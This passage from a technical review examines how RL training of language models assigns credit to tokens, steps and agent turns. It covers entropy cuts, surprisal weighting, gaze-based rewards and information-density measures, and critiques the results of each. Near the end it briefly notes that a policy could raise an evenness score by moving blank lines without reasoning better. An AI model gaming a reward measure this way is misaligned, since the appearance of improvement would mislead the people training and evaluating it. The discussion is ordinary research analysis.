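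Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed one of these differences in *More Bang for the Buck* by retraining some of the competing reward models on the same problems and base models. Their method cuts a solution wherever entropy exceeds 1.0. At each cut, it continues from each of the two most likely tokens, then labels the resulting fragments by whether they lead to correct answers. The 72-billion-parameter version judged MATH solutions with 88.4% accuracy and beat the retrained versions of *Math-Shepherd* and a similar method on all three test sets. But entropy also determines which solutions the method generates, so the advantage may come from better training examples rather than from where they were cut.

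Several later methods don't rely on entropy alone to set the boundaries. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes a "trap of synonyms", in which a high-entropy token leads to much the same text whichever option the policy picks. It splits the response at line breaks and similar markers, then merges the neighbouring segments with the least entropy. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) starts from the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keeps only words that signal a new stage, such as "thus" and "however". *PRPO* (2026) cuts at the largest peaks in entropy but requires a minimum distance between them.

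A minimum step length can leave an entropy rule with little effect on where steps end. *Believe Your Model* (2026) checks a model's confidence during generation. Its initial rule placed a check wherever entropy exceeded 0.672, the threshold for the top fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' data. If one token in five exceeds the threshold, the steps average only about five tokens, so the method adds a minimum of 200 tokens. After that minimum, another token above the threshold will usually appear within a few tokens, so the steps are nearly fixed in length.

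Fixed lengths also have a practical advantage in reinforcement learning, because the policy can't change them by writing differently. *InfoDensity* (2026) splits finished solutions at line breaks for analysis but uses 50-token chunks in training, since the policy may format its responses irregularly while exploring.

### Dividing a unit's credit among its tokens

Even with perfect boundaries, an algorithm has to pass each unit's credit on to its tokens. Guo and colleagues give a segment's advantage only to its cutpoints and mask the other tokens, which are near-certain, out of the update. On GSM8K, this raised their method's accuracy from 55.0% to 56.7%. The same mask helped GRPO, which has no segments, far more, raising it from 45.7% to 53.6%. Masking both methods cut the segment method's lead over GRPO from 9.3 points to 3.1, so much of the benefit of segments could be had by ignoring the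 near-certain tokens.

This complicates the results for longer solutions. Guo and colleagues divide these into fixed segments of 600 tokens, because a segment that long nearly always contains some uncertain choices. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens per answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 73.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 62.0% after GRPO. Equal lengths evidently don't prevent large gains. But the GRPO version had no mask, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the segments. The gap also shrank to 0.8 points when both models could write up to 32,000 tokens.

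For a direct comparison between equal and unequal division, the best source is Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*. It concerns distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher calculates how probable it would have found each part. The difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities, summed over a chunk of up to six tokens, is the chunk's credit $A_g$. Token $i$ then receives

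$$\hat{A}_i = A_g w_i, \qquad \sum_{i \in g} w_i = 1$$

The weights determine how much of a chunk's credit each token gets, but they don't change the total. If a chunk has a credit of 1.2 and its three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, equal division gives each token 0.4, while division in proportion to entropy gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. A third rule also reduces the weight of tokens where the teacher's scores jump from one token to the next.

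The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student, averaged over three training runs. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Division within a chunk | Three AIME tests | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 42.2 | 77.8 | 37.2 | 27.2 | 44.8 ± 0.2 |
| by uncertainty | 46.5 | 74.7 | 39.3 | 17.8 | 45.2 ± 0.6 |
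| by uncertainty and smoothness | 45.2 | 79.0 | 39.5 | 27.9 | 47.0 ± 0.3 |

Uncertainty alone hardly changed the average, but it raised the AIME score by about 4 points and lowered the programming score by more than 9. Testing only competition mathematics could miss this loss. The combined rule kept most of the gain and avoided the loss. In a separate run, shuffling the combined rule's weights among the tokens of each chunk lowered the average from 47.2 to 44.2, below the 45.1 for equal division, so the benefit depended on which tokens received the credit.

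These runs use the same chunks, teacher and total credit, so they give the cleanest comparison of ways to divide that credit. However, a teacher scores every token, unlike an outcome reward. The smoothness rule needs scores that vary within a chunk, so it has no direct counterpart when a whole segment receives a single score.

Yang and colleagues also varied the boundaries. A smaller student averaged 48.7% with chunks that ended at punctuation and 47.1% with six-token chunks. This suggests that natural boundaries help, but the chunks' average lengths weren't matched, and each figure comes from a single run.

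### Turns as units

When a language model acts as an agent, the environment's replies set the boundaries between units. Each unit is a turn, usually some reasoning and a command. Researchers can therefore test whether surprisal helps assign credit without first deciding where to divide the text.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with two estimates of a turn's advantage. The episode estimate compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the same task and is the same for nearly every turn. The step estimate compares what happened after the turn with what happened in other attempts that had reached the same observation. It is more specific but relies on fewer comparisons. The method, GACA, mixes them:

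$$A_t = (1 - \lambda_t) A_t^{\text{episode}} + \lambda_t A_t^{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

Here $c_t$ is the turn's average surprisal per token, divided by the average for all turns in the attempt. The step estimate has a weight of 0.75 for a typical turn and 1 for a turn twice as surprising.

Synonyms are a problem for the argument behind this rule, as they are for entropy cuts. A turn can have high average surprisal because the policy was choosing between actions or because it could phrase the same action in many ways. The paper shows that high average surprisal implies a choice between actions only when it exceeds the uncertainty in wording. Even then, the step estimate should get more weight only if the actions lead to different results.

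On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had the following success rates.

| Weight on the step estimate | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode estimate only) | 85.94% |
| 0.5 for every turn | 93.05% |
| 0.75 for every turn | 92.41% |
| 1 (step estimate only) | 84.60% |
| set by surprisal | 96.88% |
| set by surprisal, shuffled among the turns | 88.54% |

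Mixing the two estimates in a fixed proportion produced most of the gain. Surprisal added 3.8 points over the best fixed mixture, about five of the 128 test tasks. The 96.88% comes from the best checkpoint of one training run, selected on those same tasks. Shuffling keeps the average weight at about 0.75 but scored 4 points lower than giving every turn that weight, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between runs. The result is still evidence that surprisal helps decide which estimate to trust, though a surprising turn doesn't automatically get more credit.

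Commands also offer a way to recognise synonyms without probabilities. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) trains agents that work through a command line. It parses each command into a syntax tree and groups attempts whose commands have a similar structure, even if the file paths differ. A turn earns credit when its attempt does better than others in the group. The method beat GSPO in eight of nine comparisons, though it combines this signal with two others.

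### Long actions and the average loss

The length of a unit can affect training even after the algorithm has settled its credit. Suppose an agent takes two actions that each deserve a credit of 1, and one has six tokens while the other has three. If every token receives its action's credit and the loss averages over all nine tokens, the longer action accounts for two-thirds of the total. Written for $K$ actions with credits $A_k$ and lengths $L_k$, the two possible averages are

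$$\frac{\sum_k L_k A_k}{\sum_k L_k} \quad \text{(over tokens)}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \quad \text{(over actions)}$$

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the longer action deserves less credit but contributes more. Its six tokens, with a credit of 0.6 each, contribute 3.6, while the shorter action's three tokens, with a credit of 1 each, contribute 3. To correct this, the paper averages within each action first and then across actions.

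Averaging within each action equalises the actions' weights in the loss but biases the update against long actions, so it isn't necessarily a correction. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the exact policy gradient gives each token the action's full credit, and longer actions contribute more terms. Averaging divides that gradient by the action's length, much as the original GRPO divides by the length of the response.

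FACTOR sets each action's credit before dividing it among the action's tokens. A small value network estimates the expected reward before and after the action, and the change is the credit. These changes add up to the advantage of the whole attempt. To divide an action's credit, FACTOR gives a copy of the policy the environment's response and has it recalculate the probability of each token. Tokens that became more likely receive a larger share of positive credit, and those that became less likely receive a larger share of negative credit. The shares average 1, so they can't change the action's average credit or reverse its sign.

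Ma and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and the science simulation ScienceWorld. FACTOR beat the baseline, SERL, by 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points respectively. SERL also uses feedback to weight tokens but starts from one advantage for the whole attempt. The ablations measure each part's contribution in percentage points relative to full FACTOR.

| Change to FACTOR | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
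|---|---|---|---|
| no separate credit for actions | −2.1 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| no division by feedback within actions | +0.2 | −1.6 | −2.1 |

Deciding how much credit each action deserved mattered about twice as much, on average, as deciding which of its tokens deserved that credit. FACTOR beat SERL whether the loss was averaged over tokens or actions, but its lead was larger with actions, by 1.4 points on ScienceWorld. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment, but it kept a lead when SERL trained longer to match its computing time.

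## Do findings about human readers carry over to training a model?

The argument for using surprisal to assign credit starts from the finding that people read surprising words more slowly, which suggests that those words carry more information. If the same is true of text that a policy writes, then its surprising tokens hold most of what matters in a response and should get most of the credit. This argument uses the policy's expectations in place of the reader's, and success at a task in place of reading effort. Many training methods also use the policy's entropy before it chooses a token in place of the surprisal of the token it chose.

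### The case for transfer

A psycholinguist who calculates surprisal with GPT-2 and an engineer who weights tokens by surprisal use the same formula, but sharing a definition doesn't show that findings about readers carry over to training. Both also have to choose a unit, and the best unit for one may not be the best for the other. The best unit for predicting a reader's behaviour depends on the behaviour, while the best unit for training depends on how accurately and easily someone can score it.

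The strongest similarity is that unpredictable words tend to come where a new idea begins, both in ordinary text and in a model's reasoning. Tsipidi and colleagues found that surprisal rises sharply at the start of new clauses in six languages, and Wang, Yu and colleagues found that a reasoning model's predictions were most uncertain at words such as "however" and "suppose". The match is loose, though, since few of the cuts *AdaptiveStep* made at improbable tokens fell at line breaks.

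Researchers have mostly assumed that the start of a new phrase or idea also matters more to the result. The *CreditFilter* study of forking value comes closest to testing this, but it ranked positions by entropy, not by their place in a phrase, so it doesn't show whether beginnings matter more than other equally uncertain positions.

### Whose expectations?

Surprisal theory is about the probabilities in a reader's mind, which nobody can observe. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to resemble a reader to see how far those probabilities differ from a language model's. They used a regression to predict reading times from the model's surprisals, then adjusted the model to reduce the regression's error. A penalty kept the model close to its original version, much as in RLHF. After training, its surprisals predicted reading times in unseen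 data better, but the model was worse at predicting text and at other language tasks.

Yoshida and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained GPT-2 on garden-path sentences. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) is further evidence of it, since an n-gram model predicts each word from only the few words before it. A policy that is good at its task is therefore likely to be a poor model of a reader. This only weakens the link between models and readers, because the surprisals of large models still predict reading times, though less well.

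Training can widen the gap. In the earlier example, factoring succeeds in 90% of attempts and substitution in 10%. Suppose training raises the probability of factoring from 0.5 to 0.9. Its surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits. The policy now succeeds in 82% of attempts on average, so the advantage of factoring also falls, from 0.4 to 0.08. A person reading the solution has no reason to read the word "factor" any faster. Weights based on reading times collected before training would therefore stay the same, even though the word's advantage had fallen by four-fifths. Weights based on the policy's own surprisal would at least fall with the advantage in this example.

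The evidence about readers also mostly concerns the surprisal of the word that occurred, so it doesn't directly support the top-20% rule or other methods that select positions by entropy.

### Effort and quality

Reading time is never negative, but credit can be. A reader may slow down for a useful fact they didn't know or for a sentence that makes no sense. Reading time could therefore indicate at most the size of the credit a word deserves, and something else would have to determine its sign.

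Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they compared pairs of responses from a public collection of human preferences. The participants spent longer per word on the responses the collection labelled as worse. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it also appeared in how often their eyes stopped on a word. A method that treated long reading times as a sign of quality would have rewarded the responses labelled as worse slightly more often.

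Response length may explain part of this result. The preferred responses were longer, and people may skim longer texts. Word length can't explain it, because the preferred responses also had longer words, which usually take more time to read.

Where people look also depends on where text appears on the screen. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze while 59 people questioned language models. When two responses appeared side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the one on the right. In the one on the left, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below it. A word's reading time therefore partly reflects its position on the screen.

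Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy from 55% to 64% in predicting which response a person preferred, and mouse movements contributed more than gaze. But the predictions were about whole responses, so they don't show which words made a response better.

### Rewards based on reading times

Eye-tracking is expensive, so most training methods use a small model that predicts reading times from the text. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with GazeReward, which gives a reward model the predicted times as an extra input. The reward model still produces one score per response, but it predicted human preferences more accurately with them than without.

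*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward model's input by spreading each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since readers take in some of the text around the point where they are looking. This raised accuracy over the original GazeReward method by 1.6 to 6.4 points in four settings. The reward model learned how far to spread the times in each direction. On average it spread them further to the right in all four settings, and people who read from left to right also see further to the right.

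These gains are hard to interpret as evidence about readers, because a predicted reading time is calculated from the text and contains no information about how anyone actually read that response. It may highlight useful features of the text, but the reward model could in principle have learned those without it. The predictions are also imperfect. In the *OASST-ETC* comparison, the difference in reading time between preferred and rejected responses was smaller when predicted than when measured, and it wasn't statistically significant for the responses on which all participants agreed.

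Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted reading times to assign token rewards. If a response has a score of $R$ and token $i$ has a predicted reading time $t_i$, the token receives

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

The token rewards add up to $R$, so the best policy stays the same. Galliamov and colleagues trained two policies with PPO and compared this method with ordinary training and with a GazeReward model that gave one score per response. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, measured by a separate reward model, and the number of training steps before the score levelled off.

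| Policy | Reward | Improvement | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ordinary | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 41 |
| LLaMA-7B | GazeReward, one score | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 28 |
| LLaMA-7B | split by reading time | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 22 |
| Mistral-7B | ordinary | 1.21 ± 0.15 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | GazeReward, one score | 1.10 ± 0.31 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | split by reading time | 1.16 ± 0.25 | 31 |

Splitting the reward made training almost twice as fast, but the final scores were too close to tell apart. The experiment had no version that split the reward equally or at random, so it doesn't show that reading time was the right basis for the split. In the dialogue experiment of *Dense Reward for Free*, splitting the reward equally produced most of the benefit. On Mistral, the GazeReward model was just as fast without splitting the reward.

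The split may also have been nearly equal. Galliamov and colleagues report average predicted reading times of 0.27 for verbs, 0.23 for nouns and 0.04 for numbers. If the formula uses times on this scale, a verb receives only about 25% more reward than a number, since $e^{0.27 - 0.04} \approx 1.25$. A stronger weighting could cause a different problem, because it would give numbers much less reward than verbs even though a wrong number can ruin a solution.

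Using attention weights instead of reading times doesn't necessarily bring training closer to human readers. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues compared human reading times with the attention of several models. Llama 3.1's attention generally matched the reading times better before the model was trained as a reward model than afterwards.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how long people spend reading each token with that token's measured effect on the reward. Researchers could do this by tracking people's eyes as they read a policy's responses, and estimating each token's advantage by generating continuations from the possible next tokens at each position, as in the *CreditFilter* study.

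They could then test whether reading time predicts the size of the advantage after controlling for word length, frequency, position, surprisal and entropy. Without the last two controls, reading time might appear useful only because it reflects how predictable the word was. Testing 1,000 positions, with eight possible tokens each and 48 continuations per token, would take 384,000 continuations, about a tenth of the number in the most detailed *CreditFilter* experiment.

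A training experiment could then compare three ways of dividing each response's score among its tokens: equally, by reading time, and by the same reading times shuffled among the tokens. All three versions would use the same reward model and algorithm. If the unshuffled reading times worked better than both alternatives, the benefit would have to come from where people slowed down.

### Uniform information density in reasoning

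Another argument from psycholinguistics is that if speakers spread surprisal evenly to help their listeners, good reasoning might also spread it evenly across a whole response. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) tested this on reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that models write before their final answers.

They started a new step at each blank line and defined the information density of step $i$ as the average entropy of its $M_i$ tokens:

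$$D_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{t \in i} H_t$$

Gwak and colleagues measured entropy, whereas the original hypothesis describes surprisal. Average entropy and average surprisal would be close in a long step if the model sampled tokens directly from its probabilities, but Gwak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. At that temperature, the model chooses the likelier token about 80% of the time, so the average surprisal under the original probabilities is 0.75 bits. Gwak and colleagues preferred entropy because its variation separated correct from incorrect traces better than log-probability did.

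They rescaled the values in each trace to run from 0 to 1 and measured evenness in two ways. Global evenness is low when the variance of the rescaled values $D'_i$ is high:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(D'_i - \bar{D}')^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps and $\bar{D}'$ is the average. Local evenness depends on the changes between neighbouring steps. Gwak and colleagues counted jumps, which are changes more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. A trace with fewer jumps is locally more even. Reordering the steps can alter the number of jumps but not the variance.

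Three models generated five traces for each problem in four mathematics benchmarks. Two of the models had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and the third was Qwen3-8B. Gwak and colleagues then used each measure to select one trace per problem. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged equally over the benchmarks.

| Selected trace | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
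| average of all traces | 37.0 | 29.0 | 53.0 |
| lowest entropy | 39.5 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| highest self-certainty | 39.5 | 27.0 | 54.5 |
| fewest jumps | 42.5 | 32.5 | 55.3 |
| most jumps | 27.5 | 28.8 | 50.0 |
| highest variance | 43.0 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| lowest variance | 30.3 | 29.3 | 52.3 |

Self-certainty is an existing measure of a model's confidence in its answer. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps gave higher accuracy than the average trace for all three models. Choosing the trace with the highest variance did so only for the first model. Gwak and colleagues conclude that good reasoning is locally even and globally uneven, but these averages support the claim about local evenness much better than the claim about global unevenness.

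Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the largest gain from choosing the trace with the fewest jumps, from 40% to 53% on AIME 2025, is about four problems. On Minerva, which has 272 problems, the same rule raised one model's score by 1 point and did not improve the other two. The results on science and law-school admission questions are better evidence for both halves of the conclusion. Across two models and three tests, traces with fewer jumps always beat those with more, and traces with high variance always beat those with low variance.

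### Problems with measuring evenness

The two measures don't always match the ordinary meaning of "even". If 99 steps of a 100-step trace have the same entropy and one has a much higher entropy, the rescaled values are 99 zeros and a single 1. Their variance is about 0.01, so the trace counts as globally even despite its spike. If another trace alternates between entropies of 0.50 and 0.52, its rescaled values alternate between 0 and 1. Their variance is 0.25, the highest possible, even though the original entropies differ by only 0.02. This trace also has no outlying jumps, because all its jumps are about the same size.

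Traces with more steps also tend to have more jumps, so selecting the trace with the fewest jumps may favour short traces. The comparison didn't include choosing the shortest trace.

Gwak and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they divided the traces. With fixed steps of 2,048 tokens, the traces with the fewest jumps and those with the most had identical accuracy in all nine comparisons, probably because there were no jumps to count. A jump is a change more than three standard deviations from the average, which is possible only with at least 11 changes, and so only in a trace of more than 22,000 tokens. The check therefore provides no evidence for the local measure.

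Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) also published a shorter paper, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, which covers only Qwen3 models and three benchmarks. It also finds that high variance predicts correct answers, but it describes the effect of local evenness as mixed. The two papers differ largely because of the measures used. Besides variance, the shorter paper uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, and Shannon evenness, which is highest when every step has the same share of the total. It treats both as measures of local evenness, but they measure global evenness, because neither depends on the order of the steps.

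They also undermine the paper's main result. On AIME 2025, uneven traces scored 7.8 points higher than even ones when unevenness was measured by variance, but 2.2 and 3.4 points lower under the other two measures. For Qwen3-8B on Minerva, selecting the trace with the highest variance gained 1.6 points over the average trace in the shorter paper and lost about 1 point in the longer one, although both papers list the same random seeds and sampling settings. Small differences in these tables are therefore unreliable.

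The papers also make different assumptions about a reader's effort. The shorter one assumes that effort is proportional to surprisal, which gives no reason to expect evenness. The longer one assumes that effort grows faster than surprisal, which would give a reason, but Shain and colleagues' reading data didn't support that assumption.

Gwak and colleagues suggest that human speech and model reasoning differ because speakers have listeners, whereas a model can explore freely before settling on an answer. To test this, they asked two models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The number of jumps fell by 18% and 29%, as one might expect. But variance rose by 6% and 11%, although their explanation implies that a listener should make the trace more even overall. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also fell by 4 points for both models, even though both measures had moved in the direction that predicts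 correct answers. The drop is only about one problem in 30, but the experiment provides no evidence that changing the pattern of entropy improves reasoning.

### Selecting traces and crediting steps

Even a reliable way of selecting traces wouldn't solve credit assignment, because selection needs only one number per trace, and that number can be useful without identifying what made the answer correct. Gwak and colleagues found that entropy fell towards zero near the end of correct traces but stayed noisy in incorrect ones. A model that has already found the solution may have little left to be uncertain about. If so, the falling entropy is a result of success, and the steps that show it deserve little credit.

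A measure of evenness can also miss the step that caused a failure. If a model confidently writes a wrong digit, the entropy of that step may be close to that of the neighbouring steps. Entropy may jump several steps later, when the model detects a contradiction. Penalising that jump would then discourage the model from detecting its mistake.

Another problem with rewarding evenness during training is that a policy can change its score without reasoning differently. Steps end at blank lines, so moving those lines changes the average entropy of each step. Gwak and colleagues warn that optimising these measures could change how reasoning looks without improving it.

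Researchers could test whether jumps in entropy show which steps deserve credit by comparing steps with the same average entropy, some just after a jump and others in smooth stretches. They would generate new continuations from before and after each step and measure how much the chance of success changed. If it changed more for the steps after jumps, the jumps would provide information for training that average entropy alone doesn't.
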